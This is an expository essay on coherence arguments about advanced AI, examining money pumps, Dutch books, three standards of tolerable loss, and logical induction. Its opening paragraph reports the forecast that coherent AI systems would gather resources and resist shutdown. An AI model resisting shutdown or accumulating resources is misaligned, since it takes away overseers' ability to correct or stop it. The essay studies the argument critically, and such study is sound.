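# Tolerance of finite losses and coherence arguments about advanced AI

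## Coherence arguments and three standards of tolerable loss

A coherence argument is an argument that capable agents will act as expected-utility maximizers, because agents of any other kind can incur a guaranteed loss. An expected-utility maximizer chooses, or acts as if choosing, the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. An agent with inconsistent beliefs or preferences will accept some combination of trades or bets that leaves it worse off whatever happens. People who study the risks of advanced AI have used such arguments since about 2007, because they seem to allow predictions about systems that nobody has built yet. Many conclude that these systems would pursue their goals persistently, gather resources and resist shutdown.

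The usual coherence argument assumes that a capable agent will not leave itself open to any sure loss. Logical induction, a 2016 theory of reasoning with limited computing power, uses a weaker standard that rules out only losses that grow without limit. An agent that meets this standard may be inconsistent for a long time and suffer losses as a result. Whether the forecast about advanced AI still holds for such an agent depends on what each step of the argument requires.

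### Expected utility and its axioms

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. The bet's expected monetary value is the sum of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities, 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3. Expected-utility theory uses the same calculation, but with utilities, numbers that measure how much the agent wants each outcome, in place of pounds. A woman who needs her last £4 for the bus home might assign a utility of 2 to winning, −5 to losing and 0 to keeping the fare. The bet's expected utility for her is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5, so she turns it down.

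For any act *a* the rule is

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *s* of the world, Cr(*s*) is the agent's own probability that *s* is the actual state, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what follows if the agent does *a* in *s*.

Nobody has to suppose that the agent works through this sum. Mathematicians have proved representation theorems, which connect the sum to patterns of preference. Let a prospect be a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If an agent's preferences among prospects satisfy four axioms, then it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility for some utility function, whatever goes on inside it. The axioms are these:

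- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
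- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with A as one prize to the same gamble with B in A's place.

### A money pump and a Dutch book

The standard defence of these axioms is that breaking them costs money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less of what it values and nothing in return. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who holds the offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much better. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean knows her preferences and charges $20 for each change of contract. She swaps full for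 assistant, assistant for associate, and associate for full. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

An obvious reply is that she should have foreseen the loss, and in the simplest version of the pump this reply works. Suppose that only the last of the three trades costs money and that she knows all the offers in advance. At the third offer she would pay to get the full professorship back. So if she accepts the second offer, she will end up with the full professorship minus the fee, which she likes less than the assistant post. She therefore makes the first trade, refuses the second and loses nothing.

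Gustafsson repairs the pump by moving the payment to the start. The dean announces that for $20 she may keep the full professorship and close the matter. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship for free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept the assistant post at the last step, and so would take the associate post before that. She prefers the full professorship, even less $20, to the associate post. Her foresight therefore leads her to pay at once for something she could have kept for free.

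Money pumps concern preferences, and the corresponding device for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a man gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. He values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at the same amount. If a bookmaker sells him both at those prices, he pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains, so he is certain to lose 20 cents.

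| | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$0.20 |
| It stays dry | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.20 |

According to the Dutch Book theorem, if someone's betting odds break the laws of probability, there is a set of bets at those odds that guarantees them a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem axiom by axiom. Lehman and Kemeny each proved a converse in 1955, showing that no such set exists against anyone whose odds obey those laws, given suitable limits on which bets count.

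Someone can be open to a sure loss without ever suffering one. The man may decline to bet, or never meet a clever bookmaker. A careless bookmaker might even buy the two tickets from him instead of selling them, and he would then collect $1.20, pay out $1 and be certain to gain 20 cents. Philosophers who want a tighter link between inconsistency and loss therefore consider an agent that has to post odds and accept bets at them, against an opponent who is trying to win. An agent with inconsistent odds then loses money if the opponent can find the right bets.

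### The argument about AI

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) applied this reasoning to machines. He argued that a system that can improve itself will remove the irrationalities that leave it vulnerable, so systems of every design will converge on the rational agent of economics. In a paper on the basic drives of AI systems, Omohundro (2008) added that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, developed the idea further in the Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which treats the money pump as one of many results that all point toward the same few consistency requirements.

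Bales and another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, have each restated the argument in order to criticize it. Bales's version, slightly rearranged, runs as follows:

1. *Exploitability.* An agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
2. *Avoidance.* Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. So advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms.
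4. An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility.
5. So advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility.

To make the conclusion useful, Bales adds the premise that knowing it would help predict what the AI will do. He rejects this premise as it stands because an observer who can choose the utilities freely can describe any behaviour as maximizing utility.

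The exploitability premise has a known gap, which is that violating continuity does not guarantee a loss. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but will not accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same penny to remove a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, or any smaller amount. The agent lowers its risk of C each time it pays, so it has no guaranteed loss, though its behaviour looks odd. Gustafsson finds money pumps for the other three axioms but only a near miss for continuity. The gap may not be serious for the argument about AI since, as Bales suggests, one could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption of the model.

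Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. An agent may lack a preference between two options, and it can avoid every money pump that exploits this gap if it refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This objection is separate from the dispute about the size of losses, since such an agent could avoid losing any money at all.

The avoidance premise rests on how people are likely to build advanced AI. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent. They will keep and extend the systems that perform well, drop the others, and use AI to improve AI. If exploitable preferences get in the way of competence, this effort should reduce them. Bales accepts that the argument has some force but denies that it establishes full immunity, because the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh its benefits.

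A simpler difficulty remains whatever the costs turn out to be. Selection for competence acts on differences in performance. A trading system that loses the same sum to its rivals every day will fall behind, and its owners will notice. A system that lost that sum only once, in its first week, will have nearly the same record after ten years as one that never lost it. The evidence for the avoidance premise is therefore good evidence against losses that continue, but much weaker evidence against losses that stop. Yet step 3 needs both kinds to be absent, because a single axiom violation that exposes the system to a single loss is enough to make it false.

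Bales retreats to the weaker premise that development will push AI closer to being unexploitable, especially in situations it is likely to meet and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. This suggests roughly where losses should become rare, but not how much exploitation an agent can suffer in total over its life and still be a capable agent at all.

### How much exploitation?

To make the question exact, suppose the agent acts in rounds. In each round it states the prices at which it will bet or the swaps it will accept, and an opponent chooses among them. Let L(T) be the total the agent has lost by round T through combinations of trades and bets that were certain to leave it worse off however the world turned out. This includes the academic's $60 and the 20 cents on the weather, but not the £4 lost when Bales's coin lands tails, which is bad luck. Gains elsewhere do not cancel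 these sure losses, so L(T) never falls.

Three standards are then available.

- **The zero-loss standard:** L(T) = 0 for every T. The agent must never be open to a sure loss of any size.
- **The finite-loss standard:** there is some number B such that L(T) ≤ B for every T. The agent may suffer sure losses, but their total must stay below a finite bound for ever.
- **The vanishing-average standard:** L(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. Total losses may grow without limit, but the loss per round must shrink toward nothing.

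Each standard is stricter than the one listed after it. An agent with no losses meets any bound, and if L(T) never exceeds B, then L(T)/T is at most B/T, which goes to zero as T grows. Meeting a later standard does not guarantee meeting an earlier one, as three simple agents show. The first loses 1 unit in every round. The second loses 1 unit in each round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). The third loses 1 unit in each of the first ten rounds and nothing afterwards.

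| Rounds with a loss of 1 | L(100) | L(10,000) | L(1,000,000) | Strictest standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | None |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Vanishing-average |
| The first ten only | 10 | 10 | 10 | Finite-loss |

The agent that loses on the squares has lost about √T units by round T. This total eventually exceeds any bound, but the average loss per round is about 1/√T, which is one unit per thousand rounds by round 1,000,000 and keeps falling. An agent that has to keep trying options to learn their value would show this pattern if each trial loses a fixed amount and the trials become rarer at the same rate without ever stopping.

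At round 100, this agent and the one that loses only in the first ten rounds have lost the same amount, so someone who saw only those totals could not tell them apart. A longer record would not solve the problem in general, because the finite-loss and vanishing-average standards both concern behaviour over an unlimited future. No finite record can prove that an agent meets or fails either standard.

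The finite-loss standard also puts no limit on how large B may be. Gustafsson extends the pay-first pump so that an agent with cyclic preferences pays over $1,000,000 in a single trade, provided its preferences stay the same when a little extra money is added to every option. An agent that fell for this once and then fixed its preferences would satisfy the finite-loss standard, as would an agent whose losses stopped only after a trillion rounds. Anyone who wants to reassure the owner of an AI system, or to alarm the system's rivals, therefore also needs to know how large the losses can get and when they stop.

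A finite total also does not mean that the losses stop. An agent that loses ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on loses something in every round, yet its total never reaches 1. If there is a smallest possible loss, such as a penny, a finite total does mean a finite number of losses.

The zero-loss standard ignores all of these distinctions. In Arbital's example of a money pump, a diner with circular tastes in pizza pays one cent to swap mushroom for pineapple, swaps the pineapple for onion at no charge, and then swaps the onion for mushroom, losing one cent in total. By the zero-loss standard, this diner fails just as an agent that loses in every round does. The coherence argument can conclude that a capable agent satisfies the axioms at every moment only if such small losses count as failures. If the avoidance premise uses the finite-loss standard instead, an agent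 may violate an axiom today, lose by it, and correct itself later. The premise then excludes only violations that opponents can exploit forever without the losses shrinking.

### Why anyone would relax the zero-loss standard

The case for a weaker standard comes from logic and mathematics, where a reasoner can be unsure of facts that are already fixed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who has not computed that digit may reasonably be unsure whether it is a 7. But if it is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", since a true statement follows from any statement. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

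A reasoner who is not that sure is open to a Dutch book. If she would sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, anyone who has run the calculation and found a 7 can buy the ticket and be certain of gaining 90 cents from her. A bookmaker needs only one logical fact that she lacks, so to be safe from every such bet she would have to know every logical fact in advance. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience.

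A computer can work out a digit of π given enough time, but logical claims in general pose a harder problem. To rule out every sure loss, an agent would have to give probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every logical falsehood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no decision procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. So no computer, however fast, can meet the zero-loss standard over all such sentences, and a standard that no possible machine can meet is a poor basis for predicting what machines will do. It is also unclear whether a reasoner should try to meet the standard by guessing. Someone who has no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth seems more reasonable giving it a probability of 0.5 than a confident 0 or 1, even though 0.5 guarantees a loss to a better-informed opponent and a correct guess of 0 or 1 would not.

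Arbital's essay defending coherence arguments concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems, but argues that a powerful machine might still look coherent to humans, who would be unable to spot when it was going in circles. This reply is somewhat useful as a guide to what people would see. But it changes the standard from "no sure loss" to "no sure loss that humans could find", and it offers no protection against opponents who can calculate as well as the machine does.

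Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had already called for weaker versions of the Dutch book requirement, and Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one that tolerates losses as long as they stay finite. They imagine a reasoner who must buy and sell shares in mathematical statements at prices equal to her probabilities. Each share pays $1 once its statement is proved. If she prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. Once the statement is proved, she pays $1 on every share she sold for 50 cents, so her losses grow by 50 cents a day without limit. Their criterion for a logical inductor forbids such unbounded losses, at least when an efficiently computable strategy with limited risk could cause them.

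Suppose she instead prices the same share at 50 cents only until the proof arrives, say on day 20, and at $1 from the next day on. The trader then holds 20 shares that cost him $10 and are worth $20, so she has lost $10. He can keep buying, but he gains nothing more by paying $1 per share, so her total loss stays at $10. She was irrational from the first day by the zero-loss standard, even though she had no proof then, but she has done nothing wrong by the finite-loss standard.

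## A trader with cyclic preferences and limited money

The simplest agent whose losses may stop has cyclic preferences and limited money. The academic who pays to go round in a circle is a later version of Mr. S., a character in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). The paper credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Mr. S. pays his department head $25 to move from an assistant to an associate professorship, and another $25 to become a full professor. As he starts to leave, the head calls him back, having just realized that Mr. S. would rather have the assistant post than the full professorship, but the story ends before the head names a third price.

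Davidson and colleagues argued that Mr. S. was irrational before they introduced any payments. They held that a rational choice is an option to which the chooser prefers none of the others. Mr. S. has no such option, because for each post there is another he prefers. This objection to cyclic preferences would hold even if nobody charged him for a trade. The money pump adds a cost, whose size depends on several assumptions.

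One assumption of the argument is that the trader's cyclic preferences persist. Davidson and colleagues treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period of time, since otherwise each of Mr. S.'s choices might come from a consistent ranking that he held only for a moment. They would reconsider their verdict if they learned that he had changed his mind about the full and assistant posts after his first two choices. In that case, he could still pay a third $25 to go back to the assistant post and end up where he began, $75 poorer, without ever having had cyclic preferences. So a record of payments does not prove that the person who made them was inconsistent at any one time.

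The pump also works only if the trader keeps accepting. Gustafsson supports this assumption with the principle that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, and so would pay at least a little to have X. If the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of winning a coin instead. But the principle allows the margin to change from one trade to the next. Finally, the simple pump works only if the trader judges each offer as if it were the last.

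The essay *Money pumping* calls a pump strong if it returns the agent to exactly the same holdings, so that the exploiter can repeat it until the agent runs out of cash or its preferences change. An agent that keeps accepting at the same price will lose all its cash unless its preferences change first, in which case it keeps whatever is left.

### Four ways the losses can go

Suppose a woman has 100 units of money and owns an object A. She prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, each by enough to pay a fee of 1 for the swap. In each round, a dealer offers her the three swaps in turn, so a full circuit costs her 3. If nothing else changes and she has no income, she can afford 33 circuits. She then has A and 1 unit of money, which she spends on one last swap, from A to C. She has lost 99 on the full circuits, and since she can pay no more, L(T) stays at 99.

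**She stops trading when her money falls to 70.** Perhaps her preferences are cyclic only while she feels comfortably off, and at 70 units or below she ranks A first, B second and C third. After ten circuits she has A and 70 units, so she refuses further trades. Her total loss stays at 30, which meets the finite-loss standard.

Suppose she earns 3 units per round from then on. Her wealth rises to 73, the cycle returns, and the dealer trades her around it once more and takes the 3 units. This happens in every later round, so L(T) = 3T and she meets none of the three standards. Her balance returns to 70 at the end of each round, so anyone who checked only the balance would not notice that the dealer is taking her whole income.

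**She repairs each cycle after being exploited once.** A repair is a change that prevents a loss the agent has foreseen, or a repeat of one it has suffered. Here, she notices that she has traded in a circle and reverses one of the preferences involved. Each cycle costs her 3, so *m* cycles cost 3*m*, which is finite if *m* is finite.

Whether *m* is finite depends partly on which preferences she reverses. Suppose there are four objects, and she prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. She also prefers C to A, so the dealer can trade her around the cycle A, B, C. She repairs this cycle by reversing her preference between C and A, but now she has another cycle, because she prefers A to C, C to D, and D to A. If she repairs this one by reversing the same pair again, the first cycle returns. She could alternate between these two cycles forever, losing 3 before each repair. If her second repair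 reversed D and A instead, and she preferred B to D, she would have the consistent ranking A, B, C, D after a total loss of 6.

She may also form new cycles when she encounters new objects. If a new cycle appears every round, she loses 3T by round T even if she repairs each one promptly, which is as much as she would lose if she never repaired any. If new cycles appear only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the number that have appeared by round T is log₂(T) rounded down, plus 1, so her total loss is about 3 × log₂(T). That total grows without bound, but the loss per round goes to zero, so she meets the vanishing-average standard and fails the finite-loss standard.

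If the trader becomes warier after each circuit and will pay only half as much as before, the dealer charges her 1 per swap on the first circuit, ½ on the second, ¼ on the third, and so on. With three swaps per circuit, her losses are 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, and the total never reaches 6. She meets the finite-loss standard, although her preferences remain cyclic and the dealer exploits her in every round.

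| Case | L(10) | L(100) | L(1,000) | Strictest standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes, no income | 30 | 99 | 99 | Finite-loss |
| Cycle ends at a wealth of 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Finite-loss |
| The same, with an income of 3 per round | 30 | 300 | 3,000 | None |
| Five cycles, one exploited and repaired per round | 15 | 15 | 15 | Finite-loss |
| A new cycle every round, each repaired | 30 | 300 | 3,000 | None |
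| New cycles in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, …, each repaired | 12 | 21 | 30 | Vanishing-average |
| Fees halve with each circuit | just under 6 | just under 6 | just under 6 | Finite-loss |

The two rows with an endless supply of new cycles assume that she earns enough to keep paying.

A trader who meets a stricter standard does not necessarily lose less over periods that matter in practice. Suppose a round lasts one day. The woman whose cycle ends at 70 loses 30 in ten days and meets the finite-loss standard. The woman whose new cycles arrive in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 8 fails it, but her losses take almost twelve million years to reach 99, at the 33rd cycle.

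### A loss can stop while the cycle stays

The woman who stops trading at 70 still has cyclic preferences. She cares about money as well as objects, so her options are pairs of an object and an amount of money. She prefers C with 99 to A with 100, B with 98 to C with 99, and A with 97 to B with 98. Since she also likes having more money, she prefers A with 100 to A with 97, which completes the cycle. She still has these preferences at 70, but no offer the dealer can make at that level of wealth leads her through the cycle. If someone gave her 30 units, the dealer could start again.

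She could also protect herself by refusing to trade with any dealer who has already taken her through the cycle once. She would then lose 3 to each dealer and stop losing money once she had been through the cycle with all of them, without changing her preferences.

The finite-loss standard therefore does not guarantee transitive preferences, even after unlimited time. Getting closer to that conclusion requires assuming that dealers keep coming, that they always charge at least some fixed amount, and that she always has enough money to pay. If every trip through the cycle costs her at least 3 and her total loss never exceeds 30, she can have made at most ten trips. Under those conditions her behaviour must have changed by then, though she might only have learned to refuse the trades. An AI system that rarely meets anyone who knows about its cyclic preferences does not satisfy these conditions,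 and could keep those preferences indefinitely while losing little.

Gustafsson would not accept this as a defence of the cycle. Raymond Burros objected in 1974 that the losses from a money pump may be negligible. Gustafsson, following the philosopher Frederic Schick, replies that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough, because the exploitation signals irrationality, whatever the amount. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that a dealer can exploit someone with cyclic preferences, but doubts that this shows the preferences to be irrational. Rabinowicz thinks that if they are irrational, someone has to show it by other means.

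The forecast about AI concerns which preferences capable systems will still have after selection. That depends heavily on how large the loss is and how long it lasts, but not on who is right in this dispute.

### Losing everything is also a finite loss

The first row of the table suggests an objection to the finite-loss standard. Anyone with limited money must meet it, so meeting it seems to show very little about whether a trader is rational. The woman whose preferences never change loses 99 of her 100 units in circles and has nothing left after her last swap, yet she meets the standard because L(T) never exceeds 99. More generally, someone who starts with wealth W and has received total income Y(T) by round T cannot have paid out more than W + Y(T) unless she borrows. If her income ever stops for good, her losses are bounded however foolishly she trades.

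The best reply is to apply the standard to an agent whose losses don't end when it runs out of money. Garrabrant and colleagues already describe such a reasoner, who must keep buying and selling at her own prices however much she has lost. We can treat the woman similarly by topping up her wealth to 100 at the start of each round and asking whether her total losses would still stay below some bound.

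With this change, the woman whose preferences never change loses 3 in every round and fails. So does the woman whose cycle ends at 70, because she never gets down to 70. The woman who repairs five cycles still loses only 15, and the one whose fees halve still loses less than 6. The revised test therefore distinguishes agents that stop losing because they have changed from those that have only run out of money.

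I think this reply successfully defends the standard as a test of whether an agent corrects itself, but it does not make the standard sufficient for an agent that can go bankrupt. One example is a woman who would repair her cyclic preferences after 40 circuits.

She passes the revised test with a total loss of 120, but in practice she runs out of money before completing a 34th circuit. To survive until the repair, an agent must also be able to afford its losses. Competition and selection remove agents that go bankrupt, so the evidence that capable AI will avoid endless losses is also evidence that it will avoid finite losses large enough to bankrupt it.

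### An agent that looks ahead

So far the woman has judged each offer on its own. She could avoid the simple pump by looking ahead, but not the pay-first version. According to Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, the condition for extracting a million dollars this way is that the agent prefers each option to the next in the cycle even when the preferred option costs one cent more, however much the options already cost.

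The woman whose cycle ends at 70 does not satisfy this condition at every level of wealth, so her foresight leads to a limited loss. The dealer announces a list of 30 offers, and the first one she accepts will end the matter:

1. Keep A for a payment of 30.
2. Take B for a payment of 29.
3. Take C for a payment of 28.
4. Keep A for a payment of 27, and so on down the list, which ends with A for 3, B for 2 and C for 1.

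If she refuses everything, she keeps A for free. Reasoning backwards like the academic, she would take C for 1 at the last offer, B for 2 at the one before, A for 3 before that, and so on up the list, so she would pay 30 at once. Without foresight, she would have lost the same amount in thirty payments. If her preferences stayed cyclic at every level of wealth, she would lose 99 in the same way with a longer list.

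The case for relying on repair after a loss is weaker than the estimate of 3 per cycle suggests, because that estimate assumed the first exploitation would be small. A dealer who knows the trader's preferences and can commit himself to a list of offers could take 99 units the first time, and she would have only 1 left by the time she learned from the loss.

In an earlier pump by Rabinowicz, the dealer repeats any offer the trader refuses, and the trader's calculation assumes that she would choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. One might question that assumption. The pay-first pump needs a weaker one, because every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the series. She only needs to stay rational, and to expect to stay rational, at the points she can reach without a mistake.

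She might also foresee the trap and change her preferences before the dealer arrives. Gustafsson replies that the original problem does not include this option, and that it may have a cost. If changing her preferences costs more than 30, paying the dealer is cheaper. He adds that if she has to give up her cycle to escape, the money-pump argument has succeeded, since it was an argument against cyclic preferences. Someone who applies the finite-loss standard can agree and still count her as acceptable, because the standard requires only that her losses end.

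### Infinite series of trades

Infinite series of trades seem to trap even agents with consistent preferences, which is a further problem for a standard that covers endless time. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss several such puzzles and conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases.

One of the puzzles uses a fair coin that Ivan will toss until it lands tails. He offers an endless list of bets on when this will happen:

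| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | |

Each bet has a positive expected value. The second, for example, is worth ¼ × $9 − ½ × $4 = $0.25. An expected-money maximizer who considers the bets one at a time accepts them all, and then loses $1 however the coin lands, as each column shows.

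By the measure L(T), however, this gambler has no sure loss after any finite number of bets. After three bets, for example, he would still gain $21 if the first tails came on toss 3, because he has not yet taken the bet that cancels this gain. His loss becomes certain only when he has taken all the bets, so it does not count even under the zero-loss standard, which is defined round by round.

In another puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more does no harm, and if she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if Eve cannot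 bind herself to a plan, and is sure that her present choice will not influence her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. They attribute the bad outcome to her inability to bind herself, not to any mistake on her part.

This defence relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves, which Meacham (2010) rejects in *Binding and Its Consequences*. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the agents in such cases as open to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect. This threatens the ordinary money-pump argument, because if good preferences can also lead to exploitation, exploitation is not a reliable sign of bad ones.

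Gustafsson answers with a slightly different series. Someone who owns A receives an endless sequence of offers, each adding a little money. She can stop at any point and keep what she has gained, but if she accepts every offer, she must give it all back and pay something extra. Suppose rationality required her to accept every offer. At the first one, she would foresee that accepting leads to a loss, while refusing lets her keep A for free. So she should refuse, which contradicts the supposition. Gustafsson argues that accepting every offer is not even permissible under a more cautious form of backward reasoning, which avoids any option that might rationally lead to a worse result than the alternative.

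This answer works for Gustafsson's series because one refusal ends it. Satan will offer Eve the next piece even if she refuses this one, so if she expects to take all the others, refusing this one only leaves her with less apple. Gustafsson's proof therefore does not settle her case. He also admits that in his own series the agent must give up a sure gain wherever she stops, and he defends the money-pump argument by counting only exploitation, not missed gains, as a sign of irrationality.

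The dispute matters less for the three standards than it first appears. Eve doesn't have to leave until she has made infinitely many decisions, and Arntzenius and colleagues fit these into an hour by letting her decide faster and faster. An agent that needs some minimum time for each decision would never finish them. But when L(T) grows without limit, the losses occur after finitely many decisions, and the woman who loses 3 per round has lost 300 by round 100.

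One of their puzzles does cause trouble in ordinary time. A man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Each evening he accepts the same offer again, which puts off Heaven for another day, so he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that he ignores the offers he will accept later, though what he should do depends on details the story leaves out.

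The same pattern is possible with money. Suppose an investor can pay 1 unit each day for a claim worth 2, but can collect on her claims only once she stops buying. After T days she has paid T and holds claims worth 2T. She has gained T if the claims are counted at full value, but lost T if only cash is counted. If only cash is counted and she never stops buying, she fails all three standards. A standard for endless time therefore has to specify how to value claims an agent has not yet collected. With only 100 units and no other income, the investor would have to stop after 100 days and would then collect 200.

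## Logical inductors: beliefs that cannot be exploited without limit

The investor's problem is harder for bets on mathematics. She could collect on her claims by ceasing to buy, but a bet on an open conjecture may never pay out, because there may be no proof either way. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every value a bet could have given the proofs known so far. Their criterion for acceptable beliefs combines these valuations with prices, a supply of proofs, and traders of limited power.

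### Prices and proofs

We can imagine a reasoner who keeps a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and a column for every day. On day *n* she fills the *n*th column with the probabilities she assigns to the sentences. She has to write them down because her current beliefs may differ from what she could work out with more time. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but have to count before they can say the same of a sum of fourteen ones.

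The only formal requirement on the spreadsheet is that a computer program could produce it. The entries may be inconsistent, and in the version Garrabrant and colleagues construct, all but finitely many sentences have probability 0 each day.

As before, her probabilities are also the prices at which she must buy or sell any number of shares. A share now counts as worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, even if no one ever finds a proof.

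The proofs come from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws one. By day *n*, the standard example has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. A community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a public database would also work. The reasoner has to set good prices for sentences before their proofs arrive.

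One older way to relax the Dutch book test gives the bookmaker only the logical facts that the reasoner has already proved. To be safe from him, she must give probability 1 to whatever she has proved. If she has proved that two sentences exclude each other, her probability that one or the other is true must equal the sum of her probabilities for each. But this test constrains her beliefs very little before she finds a proof. She could give probability 1 to each of two rival claims because she has not yet proved that they conflict, even after seeing a thousand similar pairs turn out to conflict. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier proposals whose constraints applied only after a proof was found. The test is also hard to extend to changes of belief over time, because the usual argument then needs a bookmaker who knows something she doesn't, namely what her search for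 proofs will find next.

### Traders

Garrabrant and colleagues let the opponent know more than the reasoner from the start, but restrict how fast and how sharply it can act. The opponent is a trader, which they define as a program that produces a set of orders for each day. The size of each order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. For example, a trader that buys 3 shares of one sentence at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of another at 30 cents pays 3 × $0.40 − 2 × $0.30 = $0.60.

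A trader can profit without any opinion about whether a sentence is true. Suppose the reasoner prices a sentence at 50 cents and its double negation, which is true in the same cases, at 60 cents. A trader that buys a tenth of a share of the sentence and sells a tenth of a share of its double negation gains one cent whether or not the sentence is true.

The program must produce its orders in polynomial time, meaning that the number of computing steps it takes on day *n* stays below some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or 5*n*³ + 100. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, that this particular limit is not crucial to the definition. The reasoner may take as long as she needs to finish each column. The theory therefore describes a reasoner who can outcompute each of her opponents,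 and an AI system may or may not have that advantage over its rivals.

A trader can use facts that it could not compute within its time limit, because a programmer can write the 87,653rd digit of π, or any finite list of facts, directly into its code. For every theorem that the reasoner has not yet learned, some trader uses that theorem from the first day.

The other restriction is that the size of an order must be a continuous function of the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. Without some restriction like this, no computable reasoner could satisfy the criterion.

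### What counts as exploitation

A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day *n* if every sentence published by that day is true in it. Until the proof of "1 + 1 = 2" appears, that sentence is false in some plausible worlds. These worlds are mathematically impossible, but the published proofs have not yet ruled them out.

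In any one world, a trader's holdings have a definite worth. It is the trader's cash, plus $1 for each share it owns in a true sentence, minus $1 for each share it has sold in one. Now collect the trader's worth on every day, in every world that is plausible on that day:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : *n* ≥ 1, W plausible on day *n* },

where Tᵢ is the trade made on day *i* and W(…) is its value in world W. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

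In the earlier example, a trader buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day at a constant 50 cents, and the proof arrives on day 20.

| Day | Lowest plausible worth | Highest plausible worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 19 | −$9.50 | $9.50 |
| 20 | $10 | $10 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $500 |

The trader's plausible worth never falls below −$9.50 and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the reasoner. The trader would not exploit a reasoner who corrected her price once the proof arrived.

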